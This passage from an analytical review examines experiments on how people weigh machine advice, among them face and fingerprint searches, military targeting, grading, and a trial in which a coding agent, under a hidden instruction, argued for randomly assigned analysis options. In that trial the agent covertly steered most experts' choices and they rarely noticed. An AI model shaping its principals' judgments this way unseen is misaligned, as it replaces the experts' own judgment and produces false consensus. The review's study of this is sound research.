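The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. Whether it was described as an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% for the AI and 6.1% for the human). Neither description had a significant effect on the civilians, who switched in 11.7% of trials with well-tested advisers and 11.4% with those still in training, and in 12.1% with the AI and 11.1% with the human.

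A rough test of whether being told about testing affected cadets more than civilians gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the difference is probably real. The switch rates themselves are less certain. The overall rates in the paper's summary tables are 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, about twice those in its text, with no explanation for the discrepancy.

*What is Human in Judgment?* treats the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Given what they knew, it was reasonable to listen more to a better-tested adviser. But the description was misleading in this experiment, because the advisers described as well tested were right no more often than the rest. Relying on a statement about testing helps people only if the testing predicts accuracy on the cases they are judging. A supplier who exaggerated its tests would have had more influence on these cadets than on the civilians.

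Bailey's meta-analysis and Barragan's second face-matching study also suggest that a description of quality has a moderate effect. Barragan's reviewers heard an accuracy figure, but "extensive testing" gives no failure rate, so the operator has to guess how much better a tested system is.

Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes an experiment in which US troops' willingness to work with AI depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. This is evidence about attitudes, which may not match behavior. The airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message had also expressed sensible attitudes on a questionnaire.

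### Why the cadets did better

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training in its headline. The study did not compare trained and untrained cadets, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the cause. The two groups differed in many ways besides military education.

The most obvious difference is skill at the task. If cadets and civilians both believe that the AI is right 75% of the time, the disagreement formula implies that a cadet who is right 77% of the time should keep an answer and a civilian who is right 52% of the time should switch. The cadets could therefore have switched less often because they knew aircraft better, even if both groups judged machines in the same way.

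The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice images are too few to measure skill well. Scores of one and four are both common among people who guess every time. Chance alone would produce about three-quarters of the variation in scores in the civilian sample, so adjusting for the score removes only part of the effect of skill.

The cadets also thought AI was less accurate than the civilians did. Civilians who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed led by 6.9 points. A lower opinion of AI would reduce switching whether or not that opinion was correct.

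Kahn and colleagues suggest that greater knowledge of AI put the cadets further along the curve from the nine-country study, past the point where people rely on AI too much. The published curve doesn't fit this explanation well. The cadets' AI background scores averaged 0.41 and the civilians' 0.25. The original curve peaks at almost exactly 0.41, so the cadets should have switched slightly more than the civilians, but they switched much less. This comparison is approximate because the researchers changed the weights in the score for the later paper.

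Timing also weakens the comparison, because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI chatbots were in common use. The researchers argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that most people still knew little about AI, but they accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores must reflect the extra three years. Someone who had caught a chatbot confidently making several mistakes by 2025 might have become more careful even without training at West Point.

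The cadets were also all American and 72% male, while the civilians came from nine countries and were 57% female. The academy could test whether training matters by randomly assigning some cadets to take an AI course before the experiment and others after it.

### Israeli personnel and strikes based on AI intelligence

Evidence that soldiers give machines too little weight has often come from single incidents. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner, saying that the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of a civilian aircraft. Cummings emphasizes a display that made it hard to see that the aircraft was climbing. If she is right, the crew erred less because they distrusted the machine than because it left them to work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing.

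For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

The plan for the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* left the direction of the effect open. Officers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and doubts about who would be accountable for an error.

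In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap was largest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

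This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a targeting system proposes. The sample is more than eight times as large as the West Point sample, and the task is much closer to the real decision than identifying the tail of an aircraft. The result also counts against the moral buffer, which should make people more willing to accept harmful recommendations from a machine, especially when the harm is great. Press accounts of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, suggest the opposite, but they describe officers at war rather than participants in a study.

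### Why collateral damage might widen the gap

The larger gap at high collateral damage need not mean that people become more hostile to machines as the stakes rise. A fixed difference in how reliable the two sources seem could produce it. Suppose an officer compares the expected value of a strike with the civilian harm it will cause. If p is the chance that the target is genuine, V is the value of destroying a genuine target and H is the harm, the officer approves when p × V > H, or

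p > H / V.

This is much cruder than the law of armed conflict, but it shows the effect. Suppose the officer thinks human intelligence is right 90% of the time and AI intelligence 80%. If H is half of V, both sources are above the limit and the officer approves both strikes. If H is 85% of V, the officer approves only the strike based on human intelligence, even though their opinion of the AI hasn't changed.

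On this account, the behaviour is algorithm aversion only if the AI is more reliable than the officer thinks. If the AI is less reliable than human intelligence, the officer is right to demand more from it. Comparing human and AI labels cannot show which is the case without a measure of how often each source is correct.

A lower approval rate for AI also does not rule out automation bias in the ordinary sense. If officers approved 60% of unsound strikes proposed by a human and 50% of those proposed by a machine, they would be showing a preference for the human source but still accepting half of the machine's errors.

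### Better judgment or more approval

The gap between human and AI intelligence shrank when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky writes that the extra detail eliminated the gap, but according to the abstract, algorithm aversion was reduced and explanatory features led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

It is natural to read this as an improvement, and it may be one. Details about the evidence let an officer judge the particular target instead of relying on a general opinion of machines. But the same change in the approval rate could come from two very different changes in behaviour. In these invented figures, half of the proposed strikes are sound and half are not:

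| | Human source | AI source, little detail | AI source, more detail: better judgment | AI source, more detail: more approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound strikes approved | 80% | 65% | 90% | 80% |
| Unsound strikes approved | 40% | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| All strikes approved | 60% | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.81 | 1.09 |

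The gap in approval closes completely in both of the last two columns. In one, officers have become much better at telling sound strikes from unsound ones. In the other, they have only lowered their response criterion, and they approve 15 more unsound strikes in every hundred than they did with little detail. They also approve 15 more sound ones, so correct decisions stay at 70%. Anyone who thinks killing civilians by mistake is worse than missing a target would prefer the decisions officers made with little detail.

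The gap could also close because people who saw more detail became less willing to approve strikes proposed by humans. This third outcome would mean fewer strikes overall, but a designer who knew only the size of the gap could not distinguish it from the other two.

More thoughtful evaluation would suggest better judgment but would not guarantee it. Several of Layton's pilots carefully compared two routes around a storm and still chose the worse one. A convincing test would include strikes that participants should refuse, as determined in advance by independent legal and intelligence experts. Researchers could then report approvals of sound and unsound strikes separately.

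People's willingness to use a system does not always match their accuracy with it, so an evaluation that measures only willingness can miss a gain in accuracy. In a study of intelligence work, National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate with AI agents whose recommendations were easier to explain, but that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

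The same study found that people who did not consider themselves experts accepted more recommendations when the AI presented them differently each time. Varied presentation is not evidence that a recommendation is right, which is another reason not to treat greater acceptance as a goal.

### Experts reviewing a harsh grade

People also discount a machine's judgment outside the military. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos in *PNAS Nexus*. Two groups of education experts graded the same student work after seeing the same recommended grades. One group believed the recommendations came from an AI, and the other believed they came from a human grader.

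When a recommendation was harsher than their own view, experts raised the grade more if they thought an AI had proposed it. Parker reports that the gap was 22% larger under the AI label. Because this figure is relative, its practical importance depends on the size of the gap under the human label.

If the gap is the distance between the recommended grade and the final one, it can be converted into a weight of advice. Suppose an expert would have given 70 and sees a recommendation of 60. If the expert gives a human grader's advice a weight of 0.5, the final grade is 65, five points above the recommendation. A 22% larger gap for the AI's advice is 6.1 points, so the final grade is 66.1 and the weight is 0.39. One point is small for a single essay, but it could change who passes when many students are near the pass mark.

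According to Parker, the researchers think that experts feel more entitled to overrule a machine than a colleague. This is nearly the opposite of the default account, in which overruling the machine is risky. Both could be true in different workplaces. A grader may offend a colleague by overruling them, while a judge who releases a defendant against the software's advice may have to explain the decision to the public.

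Whether the extra correction was a mistake depends on the right grade, just as judging the Israeli strikes depends on the right decision. If the harsh recommendations were too harsh, experts who distrusted the AI came closer to the right grade. Even so, two students with identical work should not get different grades because of what the reviewer believes about the source of the recommendation.

The graders, the Israeli personnel and Holbrook's drone participants were all more resistant to advice when following it would hurt someone, whether by lowering a grade, killing bystanders or turning an ally into a target. The drone experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so the resistance there may have nothing to do with machines. For the graders, testing lenient recommendations would help show whether they distrust AI in general or object to letting a machine do harm. Experts who distrust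 AI in general should lower its lenient grades more than a human's, just as they raise its harsh ones more. If they correct AI more than a human only when the grades are harsh, they object to letting a machine do the harm.

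## Experiments on ranking and timing

Howard's volunteers judged one pair of faces at a time. In a criminal investigation, the software more often returns a list of candidates ranked by score, so the order of the list is a kind of advice. The system's designers also decide when the operator sees its output. Two common proposals for reducing automation bias are to shuffle the list and to have people record their own judgment before seeing the output, but the experimental support for both is mixed.

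### How a search produces a ranked list

A fingerprint search starts from a latent print, the often partial mark that someone leaves at a crime scene. An automated fingerprint identification system extracts the mark's features, compares them with those of the prints in a database and lists the most similar prints. An examiner then compares these candidates with the mark and judges each a match, a non-match or inconclusive.

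Face searches work in much the same way. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) describes the Italian police system, which searches more than 10 million images. It always returns 50 candidates, ranked from most to least similar with a percentage for each, and never labels any of them a match.

A ranked list of face-search results has a first entry even when the person is not in the database, and a bigger database makes that entry a closer lookalike. If software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, searching 10 million photographs of other people will produce about ten false matches. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) took the most similar wrong face from collections of 500, 5,000 and about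 24,000 police photographs and put it in a line-up. Participants acting as witnesses picked the wrong face more often, and with more confidence, when it came from a larger collection.

In ordinary work, most successful fingerprint searches put the match at the top of the candidate list, so examiners have good reason to look hardest there. To find out whether they give rank too much weight, researchers have to vary a candidate's rank independently of whether it is the true match.

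### Moving the matching fingerprint

In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested 23 working fingerprint examiners, who received lists of candidate prints as part of their normal casework and did not know they were in a study. Each examiner judged 160 marks of medium or low quality, with 10 or 20 candidates per mark, and had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, for a total of 55,200 comparisons across all examiners. About half of the lists contained the matching print, and the researchers varied its position.

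An earlier and fuller account, Dror and Wertheim's *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), gives the share of matching prints that examiners missed, either by excluding them or by calling them inconclusive:

| Position of the matching print | Missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second of 10 or third of 20 | 28.3% |
| Eighth of 10 or fifteenth of 20 | 31.3% |
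| Last | 26.3% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for the effect of putting the match first runs from 7 points fewer misses to 2 points more.

Examiners looked at the matching print for significantly longer when it came first. They missed more matches when they looked only briefly, especially if the match was not first. If the recorded times are in seconds, the researchers' model predicts that an examiner who spends 20 seconds on a match will miss it 42% of the time if it is listed first and 55% of the time if it is lower down. At two and a half minutes, the predicted miss rate is about 28% in either position.

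Position influenced how long examiners spent, which weakens this result. Prints that examiners decided on quickly in first position may differ quite a lot in difficulty from those they decided on quickly in fifteenth, so grouping the decisions by time loses the benefit of random assignment. In a later experiment with new prints, position had no detectable overall effect on misses or time.

The examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first or second candidate. In 37 of these cases, the examiner had identified more than one print in the same list, which suggests a slip with the mouse. The other 12 were also concentrated near the top of the list.

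Dror and Wertheim attribute this pattern to position. They argue that similarity alone would have caused errors only in lists without the true match, and some of the false identifications occurred in lists that had it further down. But examiners judged every candidate separately, so they could mistake a close lookalike for the match before reaching the real one. The wrong candidates also appear to have kept the software's order, in which case those at the top were the most similar.

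Another experiment in the same report gives better evidence that examiners use the ranking. The researchers shuffled the entries in some of the lists but left the scores in place, so the match tended to appear with a lower score than the software had given it. Shuffling raised the odds of missing the match by about 47%. Spreading the scores further apart had no detectable overall effect on misses.

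Shuffling the order to reduce automation bias can do harm because it removes a cue that is usually right. It does more harm if examiners still think the order is the software's ranking. Examiners who know that the order is random and see no scores might do better, but these experiments did not test that.

### Scores and layout in face searches

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 American adults to compare a robber's face with the faces of three candidates, none of whom was the robber. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate a "biometric confidence score."

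| Score shown | Average similarity rating, out of 7 | Share of the 110 people who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as looking most like the robber, but they were no more likely to pick him. The candidate with a score of 98 always came first and the one with 84 always came last, so the ratings could reflect the score, the order or both.

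The even split among picks doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because the 95% interval for the top candidate's share runs from about 26% to 43%. Many participants may also have paid little attention to the details on the screen. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true.

In a parallel task with different faces, participants picked the candidate with a record of similar crimes 51.2% of the time, although the researchers had assigned that record at random too. Police systems can show both the score and the criminal record beside a face, so removing only the score would leave the record, which may be the stronger influence.

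Naser and colleagues tested percentages and layout together. They assigned 180 people to nine groups of 20. Participants saw a face for five seconds and then looked for it among 50 candidates. They could call up the original beside any candidate. Those who saw a grid of several faces answered correctly 67% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw one face at a time and 56% for those who saw four in a column.

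Percentages had no significant overall effect on accuracy. But when the faces appeared one at a time and the right person was not in the list, participants picked somebody 24% of the time without percentages, 44% with them, and 52% when told to ignore them. The test of whether the effect of percentages depended on the layout fell just short of significance (p = 0.08), so this pattern deserves a larger study. Because the lists always kept the software's order, the experiment could not measure the effect of rank itself.

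The length of the list also matters. Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment in which working face examiners judged lists of 10, 50 and 100 images. With longer lists, the examiners made more false identifications and found fewer true matches.

### Advice before or after a first answer

A candidate list has to come before the operator's judgment, because it supplies the faces or prints to be judged. When there is only one case to decide, designers can choose among three procedures:

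- **Advice first:** the operator sees the case and the machine's answer together.
- **Judge first:** the operator records an answer, then sees the machine's answer and can revise.
- **Conditional advice:** the operator records an answer, and the machine's answer appears only if it is different.

Making a judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation should weaken anchoring, and it gives operators their own answer to compare with the machine's. But people may defend an answer once they have committed to it, even when the machine is right.

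In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had 150 people in Spain act as judges in three criminal cases. After reading seven witness statements, participants rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw the rating of a supposed AI system, either before or after giving their own. The AI's rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

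| Correct in the third case | Own verdict, AI not on screen | Verdict with the wrong AI rating on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first (74 people) | 66.2% | 43.2% |
| Advice first (76 people) | 36.8% | 34.2% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave much better initial verdicts, but they lost most of that advantage once they saw the wrong rating.

However, only 10 of the 74 ended with the wrong rating the AI had given. Another 32 were correct, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". Much of the drop in accuracy seems to have come from doubt, which an overreliance rate would not measure.

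Final verdicts were correct 43.2% of the time in the judge-first group and 36.8% in the advice-first group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9 to +22 points, so judging first may still have helped. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, provides weaker evidence of a benefit. With the AI's rating on screen, 31.3% of the judge-first group and 29.5% of the advice-first group were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

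### Trainee teachers kept the benefit

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a benefit that did last. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios. For each scenario, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. According to a panel of experts, six of the AI recommendations were right and six were wrong. The main analysis covered 72 people who made their own judgment before seeing the advice and 76 who saw the advice first.

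| Plan and reason both correct | Judge first | Advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Wrong recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |

The advice-first group reproduced a wrong recommendation in full 46.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the judge-first group. When the recommendation was wrong, the judge-first group did about as well as a third group that never saw AI advice.

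The wording of the final question may explain why the benefit lasted here but not among the mock judges. Agudo and colleagues asked people to confirm or modify the AI's rating, which made the AI's answer the default even for those who had just given their own. Yan asked the trainee teachers to choose a plan and reason anew. The trainee teachers also had no "medium" option. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

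### Advice only when the two disagree

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested conditional advice with 86 people who judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI's advice was correct for 92.5% of the pairs. Each participant judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the advice shown alongside and 40 with conditional advice.

The published percentages and the number of trials make it possible to reconstruct what happened in the 530 cases where conditional advice appeared:

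| | AI right, first answer wrong | AI wrong, first answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 338 | 192 |
| Kept the first answer | 138 (40.83%) | 161 (83.85%) |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 200 | 31 |

Conditional advice led participants to correct 200 mistakes and make 31 new ones. They switched 59% of the time when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong, so they were fairly good at telling which advice to accept. Their final accuracy was 93.17%, slightly above the AI's. It was also above the 92.3% they achieved with advice shown alongside, but that difference was not statistically significant.

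The 40.83% shows that people sometimes keep a wrong first answer despite correct advice, but it doesn't prove that committing to the answer entrenched it, because people who have not committed to an answer also reject correct advice. Participants wrongly went against the advice in 5.58% of all trials when it appeared alongside the photographs, compared with 4.01% under conditional advice, so committing first did not make them reject more correct advice overall. In Yan's experiment, the difference under right recommendations was one point. Judging first could plausibly entrench wrong answers, but neither experiment clearly demonstrates this.

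When the AI was wrong, participants ended with the right answer in 62% of trials under conditional advice and in 72% when the advice appeared alongside. Kokje and colleagues attribute the difference to cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake, so no alert appeared. This happened with 66 of the 258 wrong outputs.

But participants' first answers, given without advice, were right in 74% of these trials, already better than 72%. The drop to 62% came from the 31 correct answers they gave up when the AI contradicted them. An alert that appears only on disagreement may be especially persuasive, though the evidence is limited because the AI was wrong about only nine of the 120 pairs.

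Conditional advice still gives no warning when the reviewer and the software make the same mistake, and better software could make such mistakes a larger share of the errors that remain. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, gave 801 untrained people pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, without showing them the algorithms' decisions. Stricter matching thresholds let fewer false matches through, but people were worse at spotting the ones that passed them.

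In another of Kokje's experiments, 80 participants could press a key to see the AI's answer, and did so in about 27% of trials. They followed the advice more readily when they had asked for it, but their overall accuracy was about the same as when the advice was always visible.

### The error rate at which judging first pays

Yan's participants saw wrong recommendations half of the time, far more often than most useful systems would produce them. The break-even calculation for recommendation displays also works here, with e as the machine's error rate. Judging first gains 16.2 points when the machine is wrong and loses 1.0 point when it is right, so it improves overall accuracy when

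e > 1.0 / (16.2 + 1.0) = 5.8%.

| Machine error rate | Correct, judge first | Correct, advice first |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65.0% | 65.6% |
| 6% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| 10% | 64.0% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 61.7% | 57.5% |

By this calculation, judging first improves accuracy when the machine is wrong more than about one time in 17, and slightly reduces it when the machine is wrong less often.

The threshold is very uncertain because it depends heavily on the one-point loss, which the experiment measured imprecisely. Yan's statistical model, which adjusts for how well participants did before the experiment, implies a loss of about 4.5 points and a threshold of 22%. At one end of the model's 95% interval, the loss is 12 points and the threshold exceeds 40%. At the other end, judging first helps even when the advice is right, so it helps at any error rate. The calculation also assumes that people would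 respond to rare errors as they did to frequent ones.

For conditional advice, the same calculation points the other way. Compared with advice shown alongside the photographs, it gained 1.7 points in Kokje's experiment when the AI was right and lost 9.3 when it was wrong. It therefore does better only if

e < 1.7 / (1.7 + 9.3) = 15%.

The AI's actual error rate was 7.5%, which is why conditional advice performed slightly better. On these figures, it is better to have operators judge first and then always show them the advice if the machine is unreliable, and to use conditional advice if the machine is seldom wrong. The two results come from different tasks, and no experiment has compared both procedures on the same cases.

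## Experiments with AI that argues for an option

In most of the experiments so far, the machine gave a short verdict, such as a label, a score or a grade. Chatbots and coding agents also give reasons, and can keep giving them as long as the user keeps talking. Unlike a bare label, reasons give people an argument to inspect, which may help them catch a wrong answer. Reasons may also make a wrong answer more convincing, or determine which option people choose when none is wrong.

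### An agent with a randomly chosen opinion

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial that tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy or treatment causes. Each participant spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.8.

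The data described a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. Participants had to estimate how much the service helped and recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

Before reaching a recommendation, participants had to make four analytical decisions. Each had two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

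| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels, adjusting for differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms covered | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to their production |

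For each participant, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each of these decisions and on the final recommendation. The agent had an instruction, hidden from participants, to argue for that option honestly, without misrepresenting the data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option.

### How often people took the agent's side

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four estimates of the effect of the agent's opinion, or "lean":

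| Outcome | Effect of the lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Option chosen on the analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The 72 points and the 86% describe the same result. Suppose the agent settles a share s of the decisions, and on the rest people happen to choose its option half the time. Then

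s + (1 − s) / 2 = 0.86,

which gives s = 0.72. On this reading, the coin flip settled nearly three-quarters of the analytical decisions.

The last row of the table covers people who had already formed a view. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, reports that they changed sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Subtracting the 53 points suggests that they did so about 7% of the time when it agreed. In Holbrook's first drone experiment, the equivalent figures were 58% and 1%. The tasks were very different, but in both, participants had no way to check who was right. Holbrook had removed the evidence, and in the farming data no fact could settle which option was better.

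The 60% figure is based on few cases, however. On 77% of the 200 decisions, the agent stated its opinion before the participant took a position, so the participant came first on at most about 46. The agent would have disagreed in roughly half of those. Most of the agent's influence therefore came from giving its opinion before the participant had expressed one.

KIberblick compares this to anchoring, but it could be explained at least as well by participants not finishing their search for alternatives. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about other options, and the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

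### The smaller effect on the recommendation

The lean had a much weaker effect on the final recommendation, and the 17-point estimate is not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that there was no effect. A simple comparison of two groups of about 25 people has a standard error of roughly 14 points, so it would detect a true 17-point effect only about one time in four.

The agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions, which shaped the result that participants had to interpret. Suppose that farms using the advisory service spend 10% more and harvest 6% more. Yield per hectare rises by 6%, which is enough for the board. Yield per unit of cost falls by 3.6%, because 1.06 / 1.10 = 0.964. An analyst who did the arithmetic correctly would recommend extending the service if they chose yield per hectare, but ending it if they chose yield per unit of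 cost.

Herdağdelen and colleagues found signs of this in an exploratory analysis. The leans on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The difference is about ten recommendations among 50 people. The four coin flips that set the leans have 16 possible combinations, with only about three people for each, so the exact figure isn't reliable until the result is repeated with new participants.

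### Influence without error

The trial measured how much people's choices depended on a coin flip. Neither option was wrong, so this dependence is not overreliance in the usual sense. The disagreement formula doesn't apply because it assumes there is a right answer.

Such influence can matter even if each choice is defensible. A reviewer looking for mistakes will find none, because yield per hectare is a reasonable measure whoever suggested it. But the client paid for an expert to judge which measure suits the cooperative, and the agent may have made that judgment instead.

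The problem grows when many people use the same model. KIberblick reports that when the researchers gave the agent no assigned lean, it still chose the same set of five options in 91% of runs. Consider two analysts who have no preferences of their own. By chance, they would make the same four analytical decisions one time in 16, or 6%. Now suppose that their agents lean the same way and each analyst independently follows the lean 86% of the time. They agree on any one decision with probability

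0.86² + 0.14² = 76%,

and on all four about 33% of the time. A reader who saw both reports might take the agreement as confirmation, though much of it would come from the shared model. According to IT之家, the researchers warn about this kind of false consensus, including in research on AI safety.

IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. If that comparison is fair, analysts who gave up the agent to keep their judgment independent would avoid its invisible influence but make many more ordinary mistakes.

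Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals taking the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, even when this meant finishing less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weak data skills could explain both the delegation and the invalid solutions.

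### Persuaded, or merely going along

After the trial, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify them, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. (The agent also spoke first on 77% of decisions, but the two figures are unrelated.) 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick adds that nobody suspected the agent's opinions were assigned, and that people who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

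Participants may have had good reason to be persuaded. They knew the statistical methods but not farming, and the agent gave them honest arguments for defensible options. A choice between two options also makes a small influence look large. If an argument raises an analyst's confidence that difference-in-differences is the better method from 50% to 55%, the analyst will choose it every time. The 86% measures how often participants chose the agent's side, but it is weak evidence of how strongly they came to believe in it.

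Not mentioning the agent also fits this reading, because people who accept an argument usually give it as their reason without saying where they heard it. But professionals can also be wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices on property listings. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience anchored on those prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment.

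The two cases differ because an arbitrary price is a poor reason for a valuation, while an argument about productivity measures can be a good reason for choosing one. Still, participants probably made the important mistake of assuming that the agent had compared the two options before recommending one, as people normally assume of an adviser. In fact, a coin flip had decided which option it would argue for. Their trust may have been sensible given what they knew, as it may have been for many of Holbrook's participants.

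The trial cannot show how much the arguments contributed, because no group received the agent's opinion without reasons. If "I'd use yield per hectare" alone had swayed people just as often, persuasion would be the wrong explanation. Adding that group would be the simplest way to find out whether people weighed the arguments or just went along with the agent.

Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They instructed the agent to take a side, which an ordinary agent might do less consistently. They used one task with synthetic data, and nearly a third of the participants had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. They registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate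 difference between novices and experienced analysts.

Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. This is true whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Someone who honestly reports their reasons may still leave out where those reasons came from.

### Explanations of a biased diagnosis

When a question has a right answer, an explanation might help people notice that the machine is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

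Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and in the other three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap that coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

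| | Accuracy | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, no heatmap | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heatmap | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The interval allows for a benefit of up to 7.2 points, which would undo well over half of the harm. But if the heatmaps exposed the model's errors, they should have helped much more with the biased model than with the standard one. Their estimated benefit with the standard model was similar, at 1.5 points.

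University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heatmap that highlighted areas outside the lungs because the model was responding to signs of age such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in this patient, who did not have it. To recognise this flaw from the heatmap, a clinician had to know that the colours marked what the model had relied on and realise that bones are a poor basis for diagnosing pneumonia.

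*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a similar result from a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The last gain was not significant, and it could reflect practice because the surgeons worked through the three conditions in that order.

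### Explanations that expose an error

An explanation can reduce overreliance when a wrong answer makes the explanation visibly wrong too. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, for example, the routes drawn for wrong answers crossed walls. Their five studies had 731 participants in total. The last study adapted a method from research on mental effort to measure the value of different kinds of explanation, and its results also fitted the idea that people weigh the effort of checking.

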